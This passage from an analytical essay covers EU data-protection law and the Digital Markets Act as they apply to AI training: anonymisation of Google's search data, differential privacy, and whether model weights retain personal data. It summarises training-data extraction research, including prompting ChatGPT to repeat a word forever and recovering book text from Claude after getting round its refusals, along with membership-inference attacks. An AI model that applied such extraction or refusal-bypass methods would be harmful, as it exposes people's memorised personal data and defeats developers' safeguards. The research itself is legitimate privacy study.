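The Commission had asked the EDPB to comment on the April draft. In a letter of 5 May, the board's chair welcomed much of the plan on the EDPB's behalf (Talus, 2026). In the annex, however, the board insisted that changes to the data themselves must provide most of the protection and that contracts can only reduce the remaining risk. It also warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

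Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board also called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to them. The final decision includes several of the board's requests, such as removing timestamps and limiting device types to three. The noise does not appear in published accounts of the decision.

Rijo's article mainly covers the argument of Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer, that the board let the Commission follow a looser standard than the one the board proposed for everyone else in July. The standards do differ on one point. Under Article 6(11), as the board and the Commission read it, Google has to anonymise only the data of the person who searched. If Marta searches for her manager's name, Google must hide Marta's identity but may leave the manager's name in the data. Under the July guidelines, a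 dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everybody in it. But the board did not claim that the search dataset meets that test. It wrote that the GDPR still applies to the other people in the data, so "anonymised" in Article 6(11) means something narrower than "anonymous" in the GDPR.

Google attacked the plan more directly. It told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries in the draft format to named users. The Commission replied that Google had put 10 to 15 engineers on the work, tested for at least two months and picked worst cases, without the safeguards that the contracts require. In the Commission's view, the risk left after the technical steps would be too high only if an attacker could do one of the following with a good chance of success:

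- find the searches of a person chosen in advance
- name the author of a search picked at random
- identify many people by fairly simple methods

None of Google's examples did any of these, according to the Commission.

Its own experts focused on the risk that someone might piece together one person's searches, which is how reporters identified a woman in search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. When the experts tried to match queries on similar topics within a group of 1,000, as few as 10% of the matches were right, and for unrelated queries they did little better than guessing. With very similar queries, about 50% of the matches were right in a group of 5,000, a figure their report had wrongly given as 20%. These results are decent evidence against large-scale identification, but they do not show that every person in the data is safe, which was not a goal the Commission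 had set itself.

Google appealed the decision in September 2026, saying it would force the company to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Competitors could start receiving data in early 2027.

### The same file in two companies' hands

Recital 26 of the GDPR sets the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person. The test covers means that the company holding the data or anyone else could use, and takes account of cost, time and available technology. Data stops being personal when the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero.

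On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key and anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way of getting it. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could match codes to names. It still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who the recipients would be, because the Court judged that duty from the agency's position when it collected the comments.

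This ruling helps recipients much more than it helps a company that keeps the original records. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comments until 30 October, a company that anonymises data for its own use has to judge from its own position whether the data is anonymous. If it can still identify people, the GDPR continues to apply to it, even if a recipient could not identify them.

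A competitor that receives the search "knee pain on stairs" in Google's new dataset, along with a day, a region and a device type, has no realistic way of tracing it to Marta. Google could look up the same words in its own logs and find her account within seconds, so the file is still personal data in Google's hands. If Google used it to train a model for a separate chatbot, the Commission's approval of the same file for competitors would not exempt Google from Article 5(2).

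A Google policy forbidding staff to look anyone up would be weak evidence that the data is anonymous. The Court accepts that a legal prohibition can make a means of identification unlikely to be used, but the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as a prohibition by law, and a company can change its own internal rules more easily than a contract. Deleting the originals would be much more convincing, though a search company is unlikely to do that just to make a training set anonymous.

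Real statistics are less likely to be personal data. Suppose a table shows that 4,812 people in a region searched for knee pain. Google could run the count again and list all 4,812 people, but their names would come from its logs, not from the table. Similarly, under the EDPB's draft, an inference about a person makes a dataset personal only if the inference relies on that dataset and could not come from general knowledge or data about the population at large. A company can test this by producing the results with and without the person's records and checking whether the inference still works. If one of the searchers, Marta, were removed, the count would be 4,811, and a reader could still conclude that knee pain is common and that she may well have it.

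A company can therefore keep its records and still produce anonymous statistics from them. But the EDPB warns that some techniques can extract facts about individuals from aggregated data, so aggregating data does not always make it anonymous.

### Why a minimum count is not enough

The simplest protection is a minimum group size. Suppose Ostrand, the gatekeeper with a social network, an email service and a chatbot, publishes a count only if it includes at least 50 people. In March, 60 people in Marta's town ask the chatbot about knee operations, and Ostrand publishes that count. Marta then deletes her account. Ostrand recalculates the March figure without her records and publishes 59.

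Both numbers pass the threshold. But a neighbour who knows that she was the only person in town to leave can subtract one from the other and learn that she had asked about a knee operation. A higher threshold would not help, because it only protects people within a single table, and the neighbour could still compare two tables with counts of 10,060 and 10,059.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can change what a program publishes. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that *D′* lacks one person's records. A program *M*, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

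Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The letter ε (epsilon) stands for the privacy budget. With a small ε, e^ε is close to 1, and any result is almost as likely without Marta's records as with them. The comparison is the one the EDPB describes, but the definition puts a number on how much the two results may differ.

Ostrand can meet the definition for a count by adding random noise. Because one person changes a count of people by at most 1, it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that peaks at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The average size of the error is then also 1/ε.

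| Privacy budget ε | Largest factor e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise at most to | Average error in a count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 0.33 |

With ε = 0.1, Ostrand might publish 71 before Marta leaves and 54 after. The neighbour can still subtract, but the difference of 17 reveals almost nothing about Marta. The noise hardly matters for large counts. A true count of 4,812 will be published as a number between 4,782 and 4,842 about 95% of the time.

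The definition also shows why the Commission did not use differential privacy for Google's dataset. Suppose only Marta has ever typed a certain query, and the program publishes queries by copying them from the log. Without her records, the probability of publishing that query is zero. With her records, it may be at most e^ε times zero, which is also zero. So the program may never publish a query that only one person typed, whatever the budget. A common variant that allows a tiny probability of failure makes little difference here.

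PPC Land reports that, according to the decision, 80 to 90% of the queries made worldwide over 13 months were each entered by only one user. Smaller search engines need these queries most, because they already have plenty of data on the common ones. Desfontaines writes that formal guarantees of this kind would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility" in this case. So the Commission settled for thresholds and contracts, which protect most people from realistic attackers but put no mathematical limit on what someone could learn.

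### One person's budget across three services

Privacy budgets add up. If Marta's data go into one count in each of Ostrand's three services, and each count has ε = 1, her total budget is 3. The corresponding factor is e³, or about 20, so someone who starts out 50% sure of a suspicion about her could in the worst case become 95% sure. Three weekly counts at ε = 0.1 each add up to 15.6 over a year, and e^15.6 is about six million, which provides almost no protection. More refined accounting gives lower totals, but they still grow with every release.

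Suppose Ostrand wants to publish one set of counts and keep Marta's total at 0.1. It can give each service a third of the budget, which makes the average error in each count 30. Or it can include each person in only one of the three counts. Each count can then use the full 0.1 because Marta affects only one of them, and the average error falls to 10, but the individual counts leave out some people who also used another service.

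But to include her only once, Ostrand has to know that the same person posted about a knee, emailed a clinic and asked the chatbot. This is easy for Ostrand, whose users have one account for everything, but linking her posts to her emails or chatbot conversations counts as combining data even under the narrow Cologne test. Ostrand would need her consent to limit her influence on the statistics, because Article 5(2) has no exception for linking that serves only to protect privacy.

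The same problem arises if Ostrand only wants to know how many people are involved. If 9,000 people mention knee trouble on the network, 4,000 in emails and 1,000 to the chatbot, the number of different people is between 9,000 and 14,000, and Ostrand cannot find the exact number without linking accounts.

Not linking user data across services matters little for a company with three services and large counts, because an average error of 30 makes no practical difference to a figure like 9,000. It matters more for rare topics and for a company with twenty products, whose error would be 20 times as large as with linking. A careful company would hide many of the smallest counts anyway. A gatekeeper that respects both the DMA and good privacy engineering will have noisier statistics than one that links everything, but I would not call this a conflict between the two.

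### Summaries of conversations

AI developers already analyse conversations in bulk. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic and task, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for personal information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes and do not need to read the conversations.

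For Marta's message about sick leave, the result might be a group called "drafting requests for time off after surgery", with 3,140 users. The group's name and size are probably anonymous, even for a company that still has her message. Clio uses thresholds and checks by a model but has no formal guarantee like differential privacy, so the subtraction problem can arise if a company keeps publishing updated group sizes.

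A threshold on users also protects only the people who write to the chatbot. Suppose sixty nurses at one hospital ask a chatbot how to deal with their head of department. The group is large enough to pass the threshold, but a summary that mentions the hospital and the position identifies one person, who may never have used the chatbot. The narrow rule in Article 6(11) would not cover that person, because they did not ask the question, but the summary is personal data under the GDPR's general test. Protecting that person then depends entirely on the model's final check.

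Suppose Ostrand wants to use a tool like Clio to improve its chatbot with what people write on its social network. If the network runs the tool on its own posts and passes on only anonymous summaries, no personal data leave the network. If the chatbot team copies the posts and runs the tool itself, the posts have moved to a separate service and Ostrand needs consent for cross-use, even though the summaries could be identical.

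The Commission could object that Ostrand is still using people's posts for service development, which needs its own consent under the draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR. But point (c) forbids using *personal data* in other services, and the chatbot would receive none. No authority has ruled on this argument, but it is stronger than it would be for model weights, because nobody has settled whether those contain personal data.

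The GDPR applies to the summarising itself in any case. According to the EDPB, a company needs a legal ground for anonymising personal data, and also an exemption if the data are sensitive. Before Ostrand can count people with knee trouble, it has to be allowed to process their health details for that purpose.

### Synthetic data

Ostrand could go further and have a model write a thousand imaginary sick-leave requests based on the summary, then train the chatbot on those. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend that developers consider using such synthetic data instead of personal data before they collect anything.

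Under differential privacy, a company cannot weaken the protection of a result by computing more from it, as long as it does not go back to the records. If the summary and its count meet the definition, Ostrand can generate any number of examples from them without using more of Marta's privacy budget. If the summary has only passed a threshold, there is no such guarantee. The examples still cannot reveal more about her than the summary does, unless the model that writes them already contains information about her, which is a real possibility if Ostrand trained it on its users' posts.

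Much depends on how a company makes the data. It could also have a model rewrite each conversation with new names and dates and call the result synthetic. Marta's message would become one from "Julia" to "Mr Peters", asking for three weeks off in April for a knee operation. Ostrand has the original and could probably match the two, so the rewritten message may well still be personal data about Marta, even if it is called synthetic.

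Data made from summaries can fall outside Article 5(2), but they lose much of what made the original records valuable. In May 2026 Google offered to replace rare queries with the closest common ones instead of deleting them. In one example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". Google's method scored the two as 97% similar, although the second no longer mentions the bus. The Commission rejected the offer, partly because competitors could not learn to understand unusual queries from substitutes.

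The loss may be tolerable for fine-tuning. Ostrand can learn from a summary that many people want help with sick leave and that its chatbot's drafts sound too formal, and a few thousand good examples may fix that. Pretraining needs enormous amounts of varied text, and examples generated from summaries add little variety beyond what the model writing them already has. Without consent, Ostrand could therefore use its social network to find out what its chatbot should learn, but it could not take the posts themselves.

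## Whether a trained model still holds its users' data

Counts and summaries can leave a service without consent if they are anonymous, and a trained model raises the question of whether it is anonymous too. When Ostrand trains a model on its social network's posts and runs it in the chatbot, only the weights move to the chatbot. If the weights still contain Marta's posts, Ostrand uses her personal data in a separate service whenever the chatbot runs, and it can no longer answer the cross-use claim by saying that it used the posts only in training.

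### Hamburg's answer

Language models store no personal data, according to *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI). Its main argument is that a model processes text as tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights reflect only how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. After "Mü", the model might continue with "ller", or with "he" to form "Mühe", the German word for effort. No single token gives any information about Mia Müller. The authority contrasts tokens with things that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them.

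The authority knew that researchers had extracted training text from models. It replied that this takes expertise and money, that an attacker needs the original training data to confirm a match, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. Under EU case law, illegal or disproportionately laborious means of identifying someone do not count when deciding whether data is personal.

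On this view, Ostrand moves no personal data when it moves its weights. People can demand that a company correct or erase data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, other companies may still use it.

The argument about tokens would also imply that a letter stored on a computer holds no data about its writer, because the computer stores it as a string of numbers and no single character reveals anything about that person. The paper addresses a version of this objection by noting that an encrypted file has a key that restores all of it, while a model has none. That is true, but a model can reveal one telephone number without returning its whole training set.

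The argument about effort is better, but proving that a model memorised a phone number is different from finding the number. A researcher needs the training data to prove memorisation, while a stalker who gets the number from a chatbot can just call it. Ostrand also has the training data and could check for matches itself.

Other German authorities did not follow Hamburg. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, that state's authority accepts that numbers encoding data can identify a person, and wants providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, proposes a middle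 position in which the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The same weights could then be personal data for one company and not for another, much as coded data can be under the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on the Single Resolution Board.

### The European board's test

In December 2024 the EDPB concluded that whether a trained model still holds personal data depends on the model. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, according to *Opinion 28/2024*, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. Regulators have to decide the rest case by case.

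A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in its training set directly from the weights, or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. This assessment considers the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation before a regulator can accept that they are anonymous.

It also matters who can access the model. A feed-ranking model that only Ostrand's staff can reach needs to withstand fewer kinds of attack than a public chatbot. Published weights are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads them can attack the model any number of times without Ostrand's filters.

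Lawyers who advise developers have called the test a "high bar" (Mondaq, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*). Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, wrote that companies had hoped for practical solutions and had only partly got them. The complaint is fair, because the board puts no figure on an "insignificant" likelihood and a developer with ten million contributors cannot test the model for each one's data.

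The board's test is whether a model as a whole is anonymous, which is also slightly different from what a court would have to decide under the DMA. A model that can reproduce a politician's biography from the web fails that test, but that doesn't show that Ostrand carried any posts from the social network into the chatbot. Someone who claims cross-use has to show that the weights contain personal data from the listed service. The DMA requires gatekeepers to demonstrate their own compliance, so the European Commission could ask Ostrand to search its model for users' posts, which outsiders could do only clumsily.

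The board and Hamburg also disagree about models that a developer trained unlawfully. In the board's view, if the weights still contain personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether the original breach makes later use unlawful too. A company that takes over such a model has to check how the developer made it. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the breach no longer affects its use. A company could therefore train on data it had no right to use and keep the model if nobody could extract the data, although it could still face a penalty for the training.

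### Song lyrics in the parameters

In a copyright case, a Munich court considered whether a trained model still holds its training data. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and largely won on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data of the models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics, chorus or first verse were, using custom versions in which they had switched off web search. The answers contained errors, but the songs were clearly recognisable, and the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

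OpenAI argued that its models store patterns from the whole training set and no particular text, and that GEMA had provoked the answers. As an example of provocation, OpenAI submitted a riddle of thirteen tasks, each with a one-word answer, that made the chatbot put together lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, since its lawyers had needed no such riddle.

They held that the model contains a copy of each text, even if nobody can find where it is stored. An MP3 file is a copy of a song although it discards part of the sound, and some image files spread the information about a picture across the whole file. For copyright, it was enough that the model reproduced the lyrics in response to simple questions.

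The Munich case is on appeal. Legal scholars disagree about parts of the reasoning, such as whether a text still counts as copied if only someone with full access to the parameters could recover it. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. The facts differed, since the Munich chatbot reproduced the texts on request.

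If lyrics can be in the weights, so can Marta's message naming her manager, and Hamburg's argument about tokens fails. But the Munich judgment does not carry over completely. The judges said that a copy remains a copy even if it is hard to make visible, whereas under the GDPR, a means of identification counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use it. They also noted that repetition is the suspected cause of memorisation, and Marta sent her message only once, while popular lyrics appear on many websites.

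### Getting training text back out

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) describes the best-known early experiment on whether a model retains its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They used several measures to pick the 1,800 that looked most like memorised text, then checked these against the training data. They found that 604, about a third, were memorised, and that 78 of those contained names or contact details of individuals.

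Some of the memorised passages each appeared in only one document, but the text was usually repeated many times within it. The least repeated example the researchers reported in this group was an 87-character string that occurred ten times.

Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began to print training text instead, and about 200 dollars' worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct passages. Around 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. HmbBfDI objects that the 200 dollars does not cover the researchers' expertise and time, or the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. That is a reasonable point about the cost of the study, but an attacker who only wants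 telephone numbers could skip most of that work.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that a model generates a sequence that appears ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. This is partly why developers remove duplicates from training data.

Models can still memorise famous texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with published weights, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues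 tested commercial models from 2025. They recovered about 77% of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards, almost 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its refusals, and only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about private conversations, because outside researchers cannot look for training conversations that developers do not publish. But if most published books leave no recoverable text, a remark Marta made once to a chatbot very probably leaves none either.

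People repeat themselves, and some of what they repeat is sensitive. An email signature with a mobile number appears at the bottom of every message its owner sends, and each reply in a long thread may quote all the earlier ones. Someone looking for a lost dog might post the same notice, with a name and address, in thirty local groups. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but a notice with a different first line each time may get through. Pooling data from several services adds more copies, because many people publish the same caption on two networks. In fine-tuning, the developer may also repeat data by running a small set of conversations through the model several times.

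### Guessing who was in the training set

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without making the model reproduce it. It works because models tend to be slightly better at predicting text they were trained on. If a neighbour already had a copy of Marta's post about her knee, they might learn that Ostrand had trained on it by testing how well Ostrand's model predicts it.

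Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, work badly on ordinary text in a large pretraining set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text made. The models had up to a billion parameters, and the training data came to more than 20 billion tokens. In realistic settings the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For many individual texts, the result depended so much on which reference models the researchers used that it was no better than chance.

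Most outsiders could not afford to try this, and a positive result would prove little. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can work out how often such an attack raises a false alarm, because that would require a version of the same model trained without the text. A user who suspects that Ostrand trained on her posts would do better to get a court order for access to the company's records.

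It is easier to detect whether a model was trained on a person's writing than whether it was trained on a single text. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on emails, Reddit comments and news articles. The attacker could query the model but not see its weights, and had a few samples of a person's writing, which did not need to be in the training data. The attack succeeded almost perfectly in some cases. People who had an unusual style or had contributed a large share of the data were the easiest to detect.

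This result matters more for users' data than the Harry Potter ones because developers often use conversations for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and a heavy user can supply a noticeable share. The neighbour would learn almost nothing from knowing that Marta's conversations were in the dataset if the chatbot had a hundred million users, but would learn a good deal if Ostrand had fine-tuned a model only on people who asked about operations.

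Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) maintains that membership attacks show only how likely it is that a developer used particular data, not whether the model stores it. The EDPB still takes these attacks into account because they let people infer something about an individual from the model. Hamburg's distinction is somewhat persuasive for the cross-use claim, because an attack can show that Ostrand trained a model on Marta's posts even if the model contains nothing she wrote in them.

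### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's records can change a published result, can also be used to train models. The developer caps how much each example can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. Google used this method to pretrain VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025.

Google set a privacy budget of ε = 2 and allowed a tiny probability of failure. Barring such a failure, training is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce a given model when a particular piece of text is in the training data as when it is not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the text was included could therefore become at most about 88% sure by examining the model. Google also gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages and found no detectable tendency to continue with the next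 50.

This lowered the model's quality. Google said it was on a level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. Current commercial models are far better, and a developer would struggle to sell one that was so far behind.

The guarantee also applies to each 1,024-token sequence rather than to each person. If Marta's posts fill two sequences, the factor becomes e⁴, about 55, and if they fill a hundred, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. To protect all her data, a developer has to group her records and cap their combined contribution. Ostrand can group records by account within its social network, but across services it has the same linking problem as with its counts.

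It would be more practical for Ostrand to pretrain on public text in the usual way and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on users' conversations, where it would reduce quality much less. Doing so would be strong evidence under the EDPB's test. But Ostrand would still need consent for the training run if a court decided that using posts in it already counts as cross-use.

### After a user withdraws consent

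If Marta withdraws her consent after Ostrand has trained its model, Ostrand can take several steps that differ a good deal in what they undo.

| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete her stored records | No future model can learn from them | The finished weights |
| Filter the chatbot's answers | Users no longer see her details | Anything the weights memorised, and a risk that someone gets round the filter |
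| Adjust the weights to suppress her data ("unlearning") | Ordinary questions no longer bring the data up | Often, traces that can resurface |
| Retrain without her records | Removes their influence entirely | Older versions, unless Ostrand retires them |

Only retraining a model without a person's data reliably removes that data's influence, and no developer will retrain a large model every time someone changes their mind about sharing their data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the influence with less computation.

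Many of the methods that need less computing hide information more than they remove it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Methods designed to keep the rest of the model working left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, the share rose to 83%. This is probably because these methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding often gives the same value as it would have before the deletion. Anyone running Ostrand's model in compressed form could undo the deletion by accident.

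OpenAI made a similar point in Munich, telling the court that a model's training cannot be reversed and that unlearning specific content is not yet possible, according to LG München I. The judges still ordered it to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. They also held that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the copyright exception for text and data mining does not cover training on protected works, so the developer bears the risk.

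A data protection authority could reason in the same way, but it would have little to act on for most users. If nothing about Marta can be recovered from the weights, Ostrand does not need a legal ground for running the model, and her withdrawal can have no further effect. If the model did memorise her signature and telephone number, Ostrand would no longer have a ground for running it in the separate chatbot, and would have to remove the data or replace the model. A filter might satisfy the Hamburg authority, which applies a person's rights to the chatbot's output, but it would be a weaker answer under the EDPB's test, which also covers what someone could extract directly from the weights.

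A user whose text the model has memorised can point to the weights as some support for a cross-use claim, but such users are unusual. Someone bringing a claim on behalf of all users would still have to argue that training the model was itself a use of their posts in the chatbot.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The rules behind this test may change. The European Commission's reform package, the Digital Omnibus, proposed to narrow the definition of personal data and to add Article 88c, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. A narrower definition could have helped a company that runs someone else's model and cannot itself identify the people in the model's training data.

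The EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor opposed the new definition in February 2026 and saw no need for the AI provision, Article 88c, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, soon dropped the new definition from their draft. Their April draft also rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the article was back by October.

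White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council's position, adopted on 21 October 2026, keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The AI provision is now Article 88bis, which the privacy group noyb calls a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). noyb reads the text as presuming that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it uses personal data in the context of AI, and says the safeguards mentioned there, such as the right to object, already apply. This is a campaigner's account, and a court might read the presumption more narrowly.

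None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the camps were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). A separate omnibus for the AI Act has been in force since July.

If the Council's text became law, most developers would find it much easier to justify training on their users' data. Ostrand would gain less, because Article 5(2) does not allow legitimate interests as a justification, however broadly the GDPR defines them. The text also leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, so Ostrand would still have to show that its weights contain none of its users' posts.

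## Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic: which developers the rule reaches

Article 5(2) applies to Ostrand only because the European Commission has listed its social network. Under the DMA, a company with the same posts and chatbot but no listed service does not have to ask users for consent to combine their data. Among the large AI developers, Google, Microsoft and Meta have listed services, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have none.

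### How a service gets on the list

The DMA lists ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not among them, so a chatbot can come under the regulation only if it fits one of the ten kinds or a gatekeeper builds it into a service that does.

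A company is usually designated because it meets numerical thresholds, which Kirkwood (2026) sets out in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. The company must have had a turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

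The leading AI companies are large enough to meet the DMA's size test. The test counts the fair market value of a company without a share price, and investors valued OpenAI at about 500 billion dollars in October 2025 and Anthropic at 183 billion in September 2025. Whether the DMA reaches these companies depends on whether they provide a type of service it lists, and on who uses that service.

A company that passes the thresholds has two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide. Even then, the company can argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission had received 15 of these rebuttals by April 2026. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into the other five. Gmail and Outlook.com stayed off the list this way, because email runs on open standards and the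 Commission did not regard either service as an important gateway.

Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and the Commission took the service off its list of designated services in April 2025 because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Facebook is still listed, so under Article 5(2) Meta still needs Marta's consent to combine what she sells on Marketplace with what she posts on Facebook, unless the two count as one service.

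Under the other route, the Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds. It does so after a market investigation, based on factors with no fixed cutoffs, such as the company's market position, its users' difficulty in switching and its advantages from data. Until December 2026 it had never done this for a cloud service, although cloud computing has been on the list of categories from the start.

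### The developers already listed

As of the Commission's April 2026 review, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had eight of the 23 listed services: Search, Maps, Shopping, Play, YouTube, Android, Chrome and its advertising services. Meta had five: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising service. Microsoft had two, Windows and LinkedIn. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's search engine Bing, its browser Edge or its advertising business, which is important for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

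None of the 23 listed services is a chatbot. Article 5(2) covers Gemini, Copilot, Meta's assistant, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, all of which belong to gatekeepers, only when they exchange personal data with a listed service.

WilmerHale doubts that the provision could restrict training on data collected through AI systems, since this would assume that AI models may qualify as core platform services. That doubt is justified when a stand-alone chatbot is trained on its own conversations. It does not apply when a gatekeeper trains the chatbot on users' searches from Search, because only one of the services has to be listed, and Search already is.

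On 8 December 2026 the Commission added two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services. In June, the Commission had announced in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that it regarded the two cloud services as important gateways even though they did not meet the numerical thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses under large contracts, which makes it hard to count the individuals behind each contract.

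The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the final reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technology that makes it difficult for customers to leave. The Commission added that large investments in AI services reinforce this position. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would appeal and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud business. Google has about 14% of the world cloud market, against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

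The two companies have six months to comply, so from June 2027 Microsoft will need consent to combine personal data from Azure with data from Copilot or Bing. The effect on training will probably be small. Most personal data on Azure belongs to Microsoft's customers, such as a hospital storing patient records, and Microsoft processes it on their behalf. The GDPR already prevents Microsoft from deciding on its own to train its models on those records. The designation's added restrictions mainly affect data that Microsoft collects for itself, such as account details and logs of who used what.

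Article 6(2), which may matter more to cloud customers, bars a gatekeeper from competing with businesses by using non-public data they generate on its listed service. WilmerHale gives the example of a marketplace that trains its own AI sales functions on its sellers' data. Applied to AWS, the rule would stop Amazon from using the bookings a travel agency handles there to train a competing travel assistant. The prohibition covers business data as well as personal data, and consent does not lift it.

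OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through large cloud providers, but this does not make either of them a gatekeeper, because the designation applies to Amazon and Microsoft, not to the companies that sell through them.

### ChatGPT, designated under a different law

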